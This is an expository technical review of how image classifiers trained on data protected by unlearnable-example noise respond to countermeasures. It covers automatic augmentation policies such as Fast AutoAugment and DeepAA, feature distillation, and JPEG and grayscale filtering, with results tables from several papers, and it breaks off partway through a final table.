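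The rearranging step is the only part that might weaken the noise directly, since it moves patterns away from the pixels where the network has learned to detect them. There is reason to doubt that it would weaken the noise much. Huang and colleagues' 16×16 patches were placed at random positions and still held accuracy to 19.19%. Autoregressive noise follows the same rule everywhere in the image, so a moved region is just as recognisable, except at its edges.

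*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024), a paper on backdoors, discusses Attentive CutMix, which uses an attention mechanism to find the most influential region of an image and pastes it into another. If that region holds a backdoor trigger, the method can copy the complete trigger into a clean image. The paper instead proposes blending the region with the same area of the other image, which breaks up the trigger. This would do less against protective noise, because the other image also has noise in that area and a model may still be able to learn the combined noise. *ARMOR* (2025) includes PuzzleMix among five augmentation methods for use on protected data.

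Kim and colleagues also describe a variant that may suit protected data better. PuzzleMix already computes the gradient of the loss for every image, and the variant uses that gradient to add an adversarial perturbation without extra computation. On clean CIFAR-100, this cut the network's error under a one-step adversarial attack from 63.71% to 47.18%, while ordinary error barely changed. Full adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise, so even a partial version might help. In the published settings, however, each image has only a 10% chance of being perturbed, so the owner's noise would usually remain undisturbed.

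## Fast AutoAugment and DeepAA: augmentation policies learned from the data

Mixup, CutMix and PuzzleMix each apply one kind of transformation that researchers designed by hand. Automatic augmentation methods use data to choose which ordinary image operations to apply, such as rotating and brightening, and how strongly and how often to apply them. These choices make up an augmentation policy. A trainer can search for a policy on their own dataset or reuse one that somebody else found on a public dataset. The two options work about equally well on clean data, but on protected data the choice may determine whether the policy removes the noise or preserves it.

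### AutoAugment

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searches over policies built from 16 operations. Five shear, shift or rotate the image, and nine change its colours or sharpness. The other two are Cutout and Sample Pairing, a simple relative of Mixup. A policy groups operations into pairs called sub-policies, and each operation has a probability and a magnitude. During training, each image gets one sub-policy at random.

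One sub-policy found for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, shears the image with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Under this sub-policy, an image has a 72% chance of both changes, 18% of shearing alone, 8% of inversion alone and 2% of neither.

With 16 operations, 10 magnitudes and 11 probabilities, there are 1,760 ways to set one operation. A policy has five sub-policies and so ten operations, which makes about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. Cubuk and colleagues searched this space by reinforcement learning:

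1. A small recurrent network, the controller, proposes a policy.
2. Another network, the child model, trains from scratch on images transformed by that policy.
3. The child's accuracy on held-out images becomes the controller's reward, and the controller's weights change so that high-scoring policies become more likely.

The controller tries about 15,000 policies per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the search took 5,000 GPU-hours, even though Cubuk and colleagues used only 4,000 images and a small child model. They then merged the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies.

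The policies selected by the search differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10 they mostly change colours and almost never invert them. On SVHN they often invert colours, because a digit remains the same digit when its colours are inverted. The search selects changes that still let a network predict the labels of held-out images, whether or not the network does so by recognising the digit or object.

### Fast AutoAugment

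Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, avoided training a new network for every candidate policy. They train a network once on one part of the data, apply each candidate policy to the other part, and check how well the network still classifies the transformed images. The objective is

T* = argmax over T of R(θ* | T(D_A))

where θ* stands for the weights of a network trained on the split D_M, T(D_A) for the images of the other split after policy T has transformed them, and R for accuracy. Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, explain the intuition. If a network trained on real images still recognises a transformed cat, the transformed image probably still looks like a cat, so it should be safe to train on.

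Lim and colleagues split the data in five different ways and train one network for each split. For each network, a Bayesian optimiser tries 200 candidate policies, using the losses of earlier candidates to choose new ones, and the algorithm keeps the ten best. It runs this search twice per split and merges all the policies it kept. The final network then trains on the whole dataset with the merged policy. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the search takes 3.5 GPU-hours.

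Fast AutoAugment uses the network's classification loss as a stand-in for density, and this matters when the images carry noise. Lim and colleagues call their method density matching, and *ARMOR* describes it as matching the density of augmented and original samples in a learned feature space, but the algorithm never estimates a density.

Lim and colleagues also compared searching on the full target dataset with reusing a policy found on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small network. For a wide residual network, both methods gave an error of 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 17.3% on CIFAR-100. For the largest network they tried, reusing the policy raised the error by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Someone training on a scraped dataset can therefore use a policy found on a clean public dataset and lose very little accuracy.

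### DeepAA

AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment learn only two operations per image, and trainers still add flips, crops and Cutout by hand. In *Deep AutoAugment*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out to learn the whole sequence. Their method, DeepAA, adds flips and crops to the candidate operations and treats each operation at each strength as a separate transformation, 139 in all. A policy has several layers, each a list of 139 probabilities. The trainer draws one transformation from each layer and applies them in order.

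DeepAA scores a policy by gradients. The gradient of the loss on a batch of images determines how training on that batch would change the network's weights. If augmented copies of an image change the weights in the same direction as a batch of original images does, the copies are a good substitute for more real data. DeepAA therefore maximises the cosine similarity

cos(v, g) = (v · g) / (‖v‖ ‖g‖), with g = Σ pₙ ∇L(tₙ(x))

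where v is the gradient on a batch of original images, tₙ is the nth transformation, pₙ is its probability, and g is the average gradient over augmented copies of one image x. The cosine is 1 if v and g point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their lengths don't matter.

An invented example shows how the choice of data affects the result. A model has two weights, one that responds to protective noise and one that responds to image content, so its gradients have the form (noise, content). The trainer augments a protected image in two ways. Brightening leaves the noise in place and gives the gradient (4, 3). Posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels, happens to remove the noise and gives (0, 5). If the trainer computes v from protected images and the noise dominates, v might be (1, 0). If the trainer computes v from a few clean images instead, it might be (0,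 1).

| Probability of brightening | Average gradient g | Cosine, v from protected images | Cosine, v from clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.4, 4.8) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | (2, 4) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 90% | (3.6, 3.2) | 0.75 | 0.66 |

When the reference images are protected, a policy scores higher by brightening more and posterizing less, so the noise stays. It scores higher by posterizing more when the reference images are clean.

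The search does this by giving each transformation a reward. It takes the dot product of the transformation's own gradient and the part of v perpendicular to g, then divides by the length of g. At 50%, with v = (1, 0), the perpendicular part is (0.8, −0.4). Brightening gets (0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 3) ÷ 4.47 = 0.45 and posterizing gets −0.45, so the next update makes brightening more likely. With v = (0, 1), brightening gets −0.22 and posterizing 0.22.

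Five layers with 160 options each would give about 10¹¹ combinations, so DeepAA builds the policy one layer at a time. It optimises each new layer on images that the earlier layers have transformed. From the second layer on, it also averages each reward over 16 images and subtracts the standard deviation, so that a transformation which helps some images a lot and harms others scores poorly. On CIFAR-10 the sixth layer mostly left images unchanged, which makes five layers a natural stopping point. Accuracy on clean data rose from 96.3% with one layer to 97.56% with five.

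Zheng and colleagues ran the CIFAR search on 4,000 clean images, so it did not select for either keeping or removing protective noise. The resulting policy uses both spatial and colour operations and favours strong ones.

### What a search on protected data rewards

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, argue that ordinary automatic augmentation probably strengthens error-minimizing noise. They reason that the data owner made the noise by lowering a surrogate's training loss, so if the trainer searches for a policy that lowers the loss further, that policy would add to the noise's effect. They did not test this, and how well the argument holds depends on the search method.

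It fits Fast AutoAugment best. The network that scores the policies has trained on protected images, so it classifies them by their noise and does no better than guessing on clean ones, as Zhu and colleagues found. A transformation that removed all of the noise and left the content untouched would recover the clean images. The trainer needs this transformation most, but it would score only about 10%. If one of a policy's five sub-policies applied it and the other four left the noise alone, the policy would score 82%, less than almost any policy that preserved the noise throughout.

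AutoAugment penalises noise removal less, because each child model trains on the transformed images. If a policy removes the noise, the child model has to learn the image content, which it can then use to classify the held-out images. But it would need close to 100% accuracy to compete with a child model that learned the noise, and that is unlikely with 4,000 training images.

DeepAA is harder to predict. The example above assumes that noise dominates the reference gradient v, but once a network has fitted the noise, its loss is close to zero and so is v. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so a tiny gradient counts as much as a large one. Its direction may depend mostly on the few images that the network still gets wrong, which could be the ones where the noise works least well. Stopping the network's training earlier or later might change which transformations DeepAA selects.

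The argument doesn't apply to *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019), which learns its policy during training and rewards transformations that lower training accuracy. A policy that left the noise intact would therefore score badly.

"Strengthen" may also overstate the effect. The sample-wise noise from Huang and colleagues already kept accuracy within ten points of guessing, so a policy could not lower it much further. The trainer's larger loss is the accuracy that a better policy would have recovered.

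A search on protected data might also fail to preserve all of the noise, because policies are random and each image goes through many different transformations during training. Huang and colleagues found that leaving a fifth of the images clean was enough to restore most of the accuracy. If a policy removed the noise from a fifth of the images in each pass, the network might learn a good deal from their content, although the transformations would damage some of it.

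### Where the tested policies came from

Whether the argument conflicts with the published results depends on which data each policy came from. In most cases the papers don't say.

Huang and colleagues presumably used a ready-made Fast AutoAugment policy, which they kept fixed, but they don't say what data it was learned from. Their results show how one set of transformations performs, but not which transformations Fast AutoAugment would have chosen if it had searched on the protected images.

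In *ARMOR*, DeepAA generally restored the most accuracy of the five augmentation methods. For example, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 25% to 56% on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise. The paper does not specify whether the DeepAA and Fast AutoAugment policies came from clean data, from protected data or from the original authors.

The evidence is mixed on whether *ARMOR* reused published policies or ran a new search. Reuse is common. Müller and Hutter, for example, used published policies for three methods, including Fast AutoAugment, when comparing those methods with their own. But *ARMOR* also covers a face dataset, VGG-Face, and Zheng and colleagues searched only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the face experiments needed either a policy from another kind of image or a new search. *ARMOR* also lists its own search space, in which Cutout squares range from 8 to 16 pixels, whereas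 Zheng and colleagues fixed them at 16 for CIFAR. This suggests a new search, though the list may describe only the part of *ARMOR* that generates noise.

To make noise that survives augmentation, *ARMOR* imitates the trainer by choosing, for each class, the operation that best aligns the gradients of augmented and unaugmented protected images. The paper justifies using protected images on the grounds that the trainer has no others. By the same reasoning, the trainer in its experiments should have searched for augmentation policies on protected images too, but the paper doesn't report that it did. The paper also describes DeepAA as computing the best strategy for each sample, but Zheng and colleagues' method learns one policy for a whole dataset.

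If *ARMOR*'s policies came from clean data, its results are compatible with the argument from Dang and colleagues, which concerns searches on protected data. The trainer needs transformations that preserve content and disrupt the noise, but a search on clean data selects only for preserving content. Whether the transformations also disrupt the noise is a matter of luck, and a policy with five layers of mostly strong operations has more chances to do so than one with two operations plus the usual crops and flips. This could explain why DeepAA beat Fast AutoAugment on error-minimizing noise.

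If the policies came from protected data, the DeepAA result is evidence against the argument, at least for gradient matching. To test the argument, someone could search for one DeepAA policy on clean CIFAR-10 and another on the protected version, then train the same network on the same protected images with each policy. A search takes only about nine GPU-hours, but neither *ARMOR* nor Dang and colleagues report such a comparison.

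Dang and colleagues state that they learned their own policy from 5,000 protected images. They reversed the usual aim and searched for transformations that raise the loss. Ordinary training with the resulting policy still left clean test accuracy near 25%, so accuracy must depend on more than the aim of the search.

A trainer can avoid the problem by reusing a policy learned from clean data, but the common advice is to do the opposite. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) lists direct search on the full dataset as one of Fast AutoAugment's strengths, which is reasonable when the data is clean.

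### Policies that need little or no search

*RandAugment* (2019) reduces the search to two numbers, the number of operations applied to each image and the strength they all share. The trainer tries combinations and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. Müller and Hutter estimate that this takes up to 80 times the compute of a single training run.

Protective noise can still mislead a search over only two numbers. If the validation images carry noise, weak settings that leave it intact will score close to 100%, and stronger settings that force the network to learn image content will probably score lower. A trainer who suspects noise could skip the search and set both numbers high.

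Müller and Hutter's TrivialAugment has nothing to tune. For each image it picks one operation at random and a strength at random from 31 levels. They designed it to test whether learned policies really suit the dataset they came from, and on clean data it did about as well as the searches. Zheng and colleagues collected these figures for a wide residual network:

| Method | Search on CIFAR-10, GPU-hours | Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy | Clean CIFAR-100 accuracy |
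|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | – | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| RandAugment | 25 | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepAA | 9 | 97.56% | 84.02% |
| TrivialAugment, stronger operations | 0 | 97.46% | 84.33% |

The automatic methods have accuracies within 0.3 points of one another on clean CIFAR-10, but they may perform differently on protected data. Clean accuracy doesn't measure what a policy does to protective noise, so two policies could preserve content equally well while only one disrupts the noise.

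TrivialAugment picks its operations at random, so it can't learn to preserve the noise. However, it applies only one operation to each image besides the standard crops and flips, and a single mild rotation or change of brightness may leave the shortcut usable. Zheng and colleagues tested a version called DeepTA that stacks several random TrivialAugment layers. It was less accurate than DeepAA on clean data, but on protected data it would apply a long sequence of transformations without a policy search that the noise could bias.

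## Feature distillation and JPEG compression

In work on protective noise, "feature distillation" means a redesigned form of JPEG compression. It is unrelated to the better-known technique in which a small student network learns to reproduce the features of a larger teacher network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed the JPEG method in *Feature Distillation* to defend trained networks against perturbed test images, and *ARMOR* later applied it to protected training images.

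Unlike most augmentations, compression produces the same version of an image every time, so it works more like a filter. It is natural to try because JPEG discards details that people don't notice, such as protective noise.

### How JPEG rounds away detail

Berns (2021), in *Exploring Unlearnable Examples*, describes the steps of JPEG compression:

1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.
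2. Reduce the resolution of the two colour channels, because people see colour less sharply than brightness.
3. Subtract 128 from every value, cut each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and apply a discrete cosine transform. This turns the 64 pixel values of a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a completely flat block (the lowest frequency) to a fine checkerboard (the highest).
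4. Divide each coefficient by a number called the quantization step and round to the nearest whole number. Each of the 64 frequencies has its own step.
5. Store the whole numbers with Huffman coding, which loses no information.

To open the file, software multiplies each whole number by its step and reverses the transform. What the rounding removed does not come back.

Suppose a coefficient is 6 in the original image and protective noise raises it to 9. Dividing by a step of 20 gives 0.3 and 0.45, which both round to 0. This removes the noise, but also the faint detail that the 6 represented. Dividing by a step of 3 gives exactly 2 and 3, which decompress to 6 and 9, so the noise remains.

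Rounding can also enlarge the noise. If the noise raises a coefficient from 28 to 31, dividing by a step of 20 gives 1.4 and 1.55, which round to 1 and 2 and decompress to 20 and 40. The difference grows from 3 to 20. If coefficient values are spread evenly, this happens to about 3 in every 20, so the average difference is still 3. Rounding therefore removes noise reliably only where the image's own coefficients are close to zero. In photographs those are mostly the high frequencies, so low-frequency noise should be harder to remove.

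### How feature distillation chooses its steps

*Feature Distillation* starts from the largest change that noise can make to a coefficient. If no pixel moves by more than ε, no coefficient moves by more than 8ε. The extreme case is a block in which every pixel moves by ε in the same direction. Rounding cancels a change smaller than half a step, at least if the coefficient started on a multiple of the step, so the rule is

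step > 16ε

In the paper's tests on noise of about 1.3 to 3.8 colour levels, the steps this rule predicted agreed well with the ones that worked. For the usual budget of 8 levels, the step would have to exceed 128.

Steps that large also destroy image content, so the method uses smaller steps for the coefficients that vary most across clean images, on the theory that these carry more of what a network uses. The 15 most variable coefficients get a step of 20 and the other 49 get 30. The original paper found these values by experiment, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of defences against perturbed images, notes that users have to do the same. By the original paper's rule, a step of 30 is guaranteed to remove only noise below 1.9 levels, less than a quarter of what a data owner typically uses.

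Feature distillation has two forms. The one-pass form divides and rounds the values in an ordinary JPEG file a second time when opening it. This can enlarge noise, as in the example of 28 and 31. The two-pass form avoids this by also rounding the image in the camera, before anyone perturbs it. The first pass turns 28 into 20, noise of 3 raises that to 23, and the second pass returns it to 20.

On perturbed ImageNet test images, a MobileNet network scored an average of 3.5% across six attacks without a defence, 56% with one pass and 91% with two. But a trainer who scrapes protected images receives them with the noise already added, so the trainer gets the benefit of only one pass unless the owner's camera applied the other.

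Compression used to defend a finished network has to be gentle, because the network learned from uncompressed images. Plain JPEG at quality 50, on a scale where 100 is the gentlest, lowered MobileNet's accuracy on clean images by about 8 points. Someone training a new network can compress much harder, because the network learns from the compressed images and can adapt to them.

Noise added to a test image fails once it no longer pushes the image into the wrong class, but protective noise can keep working as long as what remains of it predicts the label. Results on test images are therefore a poor guide to results in training. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) cites an experiment in which JPEG at quality 10 undid at most 30% of one attack's successful perturbations, though these were up to 16 pixel levels in size. The same quality setting worked very well against protective noise in training.

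### The grayscale result

The first evidence that simple filtering could defeat protective noise came from colour. In a bachelor's thesis of June 2021, Berns looked at error-minimizing noise and saw mostly magenta and green, often alternating in dots or lines. These are opposite colours, so converting an image to grayscale removes most of the contrast between them. If the noise adds 8 to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, brightness changes by

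0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 8 + 0.114 × 8 ≈ −1.4

so grayscale shrinks the noise to about a sixth of its size. If the noise adds 8 to all three channels, brightness changes by the full 8 and grayscale doesn't help.

Berns trained ResNet-18 on grayscale versions of protected CIFAR-10 images and tested it on ordinary colour images. With sample-wise noise, accuracy rose from 24.22% to 90.40%, or 93% of what the noise had cost. Class-wise noise held up better, at 62.16%. It also depended on the budget: with noise of at most 2 levels, grayscale gave 88.92%, and with at most 4 levels, 75.34%. This fits the arithmetic, since a sixth of a larger perturbation is more likely to remain usable, especially when every image in a class shares the pattern. (Berns used a clean validation set to choose the best version of each network, which a trainer might not have.)

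Liu, Zhao and colleagues confirmed the main result in *Going Grayscale* (November 2021). Averaged over five runs, grayscale raised accuracy on sample-wise error-minimizing noise from 24.47% to 90.06%, compared with 84.75% for adversarial training and 51.01% for Mixup. They also reduced the colour depth to 2 bits, or four values per channel, which gave 41.65% accuracy.

However, the noise did not have to rely on colour. When the same researchers gave each perturbation equal values in all three channels, and cropped and flipped the images while optimising it, accuracy was about 25% with or without grayscale training. Berns had used a weaker restriction, making the noise on grayscale images but still allowing it to contain colour. Grayscale training then reached 50.34% on the class-wise version. Adding strong JPEG compression raised that to 83.88%, so compression could remove patterns that grayscale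 left behind.

### Image shortcut squeezing

In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson turned these findings into a general method called image shortcut squeezing, which converts the training images to grayscale or compresses them heavily with JPEG, then trains the model as usual. They tested twelve kinds of protective noise to show that a practical countermeasure existed, contrary to what researchers generally believed at the time. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for seven of them, with JPEG at quality 10.

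| Noise | Surrogate used to make it | No countermeasure | Reduced bit depth | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 94.68% | 88.65% | 92.41% | 85.38% |
| Error-minimizing | Briefly trained | 21.05% | 36.46% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| REM | Briefly trained | 25.44% | 40.77% | 92.84% | 82.28% |
| NTGA | Kernel | 42.46% | 62.50% | 74.32% | 69.49% |
| TAP | Fully trained | 8.17% | 45.99% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
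| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | None | 19.07% | 66.19% | 82.47% | 83.01% |
| AR | None | 13.28% | 31.54% | 34.04% | 85.15% |
| One-pixel | None | 36.55% | 53.76% | 42.44% | 82.53% |

Grayscale recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise and REM, but almost none of the accuracy lost to TAP. Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute this difference to how long the surrogate is trained. Networks tend to learn broad, low-frequency patterns first and fine detail later. Noise made with a briefly trained surrogate therefore consists mostly of smooth patches that differ in colour, and grayscale removes those colour differences. TAP uses a fully trained surrogate, which responds to fine texture, so its noise is high-frequency. Grayscale leaves this noise in place, while JPEG compression removes it by rounding.

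The explanation is less complete for noise made without a surrogate. Autoregressive noise is a fine texture, so JPEG should remove it, and accuracy after JPEG compression came within a quarter of a point of JPEG's result on clean data. Grayscale training images gave only 34.04% accuracy, but the researchers report 69.37% when they also converted the test images to grayscale. Some of the apparent failure may come from training on grey images and testing on colour ones.

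JPEG also did well against error-minimizing noise, although low-frequency noise is harder to round away. Its treatment of colour probably helps, because step 2 blurs the colour channels and the most common JPEG software uses colour rounding steps of at least 85 at quality 10. In the table, JPEG fell more than five points below its clean result only against NTGA.

Reducing the bit depth also rounds values, but it rounds pixel values instead of frequency coefficients. With four evenly spaced levels per channel, neighbouring levels are 85 apart. Changing a pixel by 8 then has no effect on its rounded value about nine times in ten and otherwise moves it by 85, so the average change is still 8. Pixel values do not cluster around zero as high-frequency coefficients do, so no large group of them reliably rounds to the same value with and without the noise. This may be why bit-depth reduction does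 worse than JPEG against every noise in the table. Posterizing, an operation in learned augmentation policies, is a mild form of bit-depth reduction, and *ARMOR*'s search space never goes below 4 bits, or 16 levels.

All of this assumes that the owner added something small to the image. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* deals with a protection that blurs every image in a class in the same way, so that the network learns to recognise the blur. JPEG is unlikely to help, because it removes high frequencies, which the blur has already weakened. In the paper's experiments, sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies made the data more useful for training.

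### Why strong JPEG recovered more than feature distillation

Against error-minimizing noise, plain JPEG recovered 82% of the lost accuracy in tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson. Feature distillation, which redesigns JPEG for neural networks and was meant to improve on it, recovered only 9% in *ARMOR*. Both studies used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a noise budget of 8 levels.

The most likely reason feature distillation did worse than JPEG is that it compressed less. The published version uses quantization steps of 20 and 30 for brightness, while common JPEG software uses steps of 50 to 255 at quality 10. When Liu, Zhao and Larson varied the JPEG quality on error-minimizing noise, accuracy fell from 81.50% at quality 10 to 21.98% at quality 90, about the same as with no compression. Compression strength alone can therefore explain a gap of this size.

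*ARMOR* doesn't report which steps it used, or whether it used one pass or two, but its clean-data results suggest that the compression was mild. Feature distillation lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about one point, from 94.09% to 92.91%, while JPEG at quality 10 lowered it by more than nine. The comparison isn't exact, because feature distillation is designed to preserve the content that networks use, but rounding as coarse as JPEG's would probably have lowered accuracy by more than a point.

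Small quantization steps should be especially weak against low-frequency noise. The cosine transform preserves the total squared size of the noise, so noise of 8 levels at every pixel changes each coefficient by only 8 if it spreads evenly over the 64 frequencies. A step of 20 rounds that change to zero wherever the image's own coefficient is near zero. If the noise is all in the lowest frequency, it changes one coefficient by 64, which is too large for a step of 20 or 30 to remove. *ARMOR*'s results partly fit this, with 31% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, 33% on REM and 68% on TAP, but its 82% on NTGA does not.

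NTGA is also the case where feature distillation beat strong JPEG, which reached 69%. Compression strength can't explain this result, because it goes in the opposite direction. The two papers may have made their NTGA noise differently. *ARMOR*'s version held accuracy to 34% without augmentation, so it was not simply weaker, but it may have been more fragile, for example by depending on small details that even mild rounding destroys. Neither paper provides enough information to settle this.

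Training differences probably matter less. *ARMOR* trained its networks for 100 epochs and Liu, Zhao and Larson trained theirs for 60, but the networks scored within a point of each other on clean data and within about four points on error-minimizing noise. A mismatch between compressed training images and uncompressed test images can't explain much either, because it would have lowered *ARMOR*'s clean result too.

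How *ARMOR* applied the compression could matter more. Augmentation often adds altered images to the originals or alters only some of them. If *ARMOR* did either with feature distillation, much of the noise would have reached the network untouched, and the compression would also have reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. Image shortcut squeezing compresses every training image, so the network never trains on the uncompressed noise. This explanation fits the low accuracy on error-minimizing noise about as well as mild steps do, but it makes the NTGA result even harder to explain.

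### What compression costs on clean images

Compression lowers accuracy on clean images, which matters to a trainer who isn't sure whether a dataset carries noise. On CIFAR-10, grayscale lowers accuracy by about two points, reducing the bit depth by about six and JPEG at quality 10 by nine. Berns combined grayscale with three strengths of JPEG and got between 87.56% and 90.04%, compared with 95.17% for ordinary training. In *Going Grayscale*, adversarial training reached 85.30% on clean data, about the same as JPEG at quality 10.

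The loss of accuracy may be smaller on larger images. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 blocks of 8×8 pixels, so a single block can hold an animal's whole head, while a 224×224 image contains 784 blocks. In *ARMOR*, feature distillation lowered accuracy by about three points on clean CIFAR-100, whose images are also 32×32. Accuracy rose by roughly two points on Mini-ImageNet and VGG-Face, which both had 224×224 images.

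Feature distillation might also offer a better trade-off at higher strength. *Feature Distillation* tested steps three times as large, 60 and 90, against an attack that adapts to the defence. Without retraining, a network's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 78% to 74% with feature distillation and to 61% with JPEG at quality 10. On the perturbed images, its accuracy was 60% with feature distillation and 45% with JPEG. Steps of 60 and 90 are still below the 128 that the paper's rule requires for noise of 8 levels, but JPEG worked even though its steps at the lowest frequencies are also below 128.

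The filter that reduces clean accuracy the least is useful only if it suits the noise. On clean CIFAR-10, training with grayscale gives accuracy seven points higher than training with JPEG, but on data protected with TAP, a network trained with grayscale is right only 9% of the time. A data owner can also prepare for JPEG by optimising the noise through a differentiable approximation of the compression.

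## A 2025 comparison of five augmentation methods

The feature distillation results in *ARMOR* are part of a wider comparison. In January 2025, Xueluan Gong and colleagues trained networks on protected images with Mixup, feature distillation, PuzzleMix, Fast AutoAugment and DeepAA. They used four datasets and, for DeepAA, five networks on each, whereas the 2021 test by Huang and colleagues covered one dataset and one network. Gong and colleagues wanted to show that existing noises fail under augmentation, to motivate a new noise of their own.

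### Datasets, noises and baselines

Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, have small images. The other two, Mini-ImageNet and a part of VGG-Face, have larger ones. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 40,000 training images, and the part of VGG-Face has 53,811 training photos of 200 people. The comparison of all five methods used ResNet-18.

Gong and colleagues protected every training image with its own perturbation, using error-minimizing noise, REM, TAP or NTGA. They also tried random noise, error-maximizing noise and an untargeted version of TAP. With these three, CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 94%, 91% and 85% without augmentation, so there was little protection to undo.

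The 2025 comparison's "no augmentation" baseline probably includes ordinary crops and flips, since ResNet-18 reached 94.09% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 in that setting. When Liu and colleagues trained the same network in 2026 with no augmentation of any kind, it reached only 83.93%. Adding crops and flips raised that to 91.45%.

Each result in *ARMOR* is a single accuracy with no spread between runs, so differences of two or three points may mean nothing.

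### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean test accuracy for ResNet-18, with the share of lost accuracy recovered in brackets.

| Augmentation | Error-minimizing | REM | TAP | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.08% | 24.15% | 20.74% | 33.88% |
| Mixup | 33.65% (12%) | 31.58% (11%) | 32.78% (16%) | 44.66% (18%) |
| Feature distillation | 31.17% (9%) | 32.67% (12%) | 68.11% (65%) | 81.58% (79%) |
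| PuzzleMix | 40.52% (22%) | 40.43% (23%) | 45.53% (34%) | 34.85% (2%) |
| Fast AutoAugment | 44.00% (27%) | 38.40% (20%) | 42.71% (30%) | 86.96% (88%) |
| DeepAA | 56.05% (45%) | 43.25% (27%) | 40.20% (27%) | 90.71% (94%) |

The results depended as much on the noise as on the augmentation. DeepAA did best against three of the noises but came fourth of five against TAP, where feature distillation recovered more than twice as much. DeepAA almost completely undid NTGA, while PuzzleMix had no effect on it.

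The NTGA pattern repeats on CIFAR-100, where PuzzleMix recovered 4% of the lost accuracy, Fast AutoAugment 59%, DeepAA 60% and feature distillation 65%. This may be because the noise depends on fine details. Rotating, recolouring or recompressing an image disturbs those details, while PuzzleMix builds its images largely from unaltered pieces of the originals.

PuzzleMix may preserve the most useful noise, but it did better against the other noises than that would suggest. It beat plain Mixup on error-minimizing noise, REM and TAP. Its largest share on CIFAR-10 was against TAP. Networks still learn a good deal about image content under that noise, so the salient regions may have contained real objects. Gong and colleagues did not test CutMix, so it is hard to separate the effect of saliency from that of cutting and pasting.

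PuzzleMix may also be capable of better results than the 2025 comparison found. In that comparison, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 71.84% to 68.65%. Kim and colleagues had measured a gain of about five points on the same dataset, though with a wide residual network.

### Why DeepAA may work on error-minimizing noise

Colour is a likely explanation for DeepAA's lead on error-minimizing noise. Liu and colleagues tested single transformations in 2026, each on top of crops and flips:

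| Transformation | Error-minimizing | REM | TAP | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 24.82% | 23.24% | 19.11% | 30.22% |
| Rotation | 28.67% | 22.71% | 21.18% | 29.45% |
| Change of perspective | 29.77% | 26.16% | 21.47% | 31.42% |
| Shuffled colour channels | 57.64% | 64.37% | 13.56% | 56.21% |
| Grayscale | 89.15% | 69.35% | 19.38% | 70.55% |

Changing the geometry of the image barely helped against any of the four noises, but changing its colours helped a great deal against all of them except TAP.

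*ARMOR* lists an operation that can cut an image's colour saturation to a tenth, which makes it nearly grayscale. DeepAA's longer sequences of operations are more likely to include it, which would explain why DeepAA beat Fast AutoAugment on error-minimizing noise and did comparatively badly on TAP. Colour doesn't explain why DeepAA was so much less effective against REM than shuffling the channels, unless DeepAA changed colour strongly in only some of the images. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation by removing the colour operations from the policy.

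The table also suggests that the five methods understate what a trainer can do. Shuffling the colour channels takes almost no computation, and it matched DeepAA on error-minimizing noise and beat it by 21 points on REM. (The two sets of results come from different copies of each noise, so small gaps between them don't matter.)

### Other networks and larger images

The abstract of *ARMOR* puts the effect of augmentation at 21.3% to 66.1%. This is the best case for error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, from a wide residual network trained with DeepAA:

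| Network | Without augmentation | With DeepAA | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 25.59% | 62.69% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.08% | 56.05% | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.19% | 51.01% | 42% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.70% | 57.32% | 49% |
| Wide residual network | 21.38% | 66.14% | 60% |

The rankings of the other noises varied less. Across the same five networks, DeepAA recovered 78% to 95% of the accuracy lost to NTGA, 27% to 36% of that lost to REM and 26% to 31% of that lost to TAP.

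REM therefore withstands DeepAA better than error-minimizing noise does, although its designers built it to survive adversarial training. In Gong and colleagues' timings for CIFAR-10, REM took 40.5 hours to generate and error-minimizing noise took 0.56 hours. With about 72 times the computing time, an owner lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with DeepAA by another 13 points.

Results on CIFAR-100 resemble those on CIFAR-10, but on Mini-ImageNet the gap between DeepAA and the rest is much wider. These are the accuracies for error-minimizing noise:

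| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Share recovered | Mini-ImageNet | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19% | – | 14.98% | – |
| Mixup | 18.02% | 5% | 17.79% | 5% |
| Feature distillation | 22.08% | 12% | 21.40% | 11% |
| PuzzleMix | 28.57% | 24% | 18.14% | 5% |
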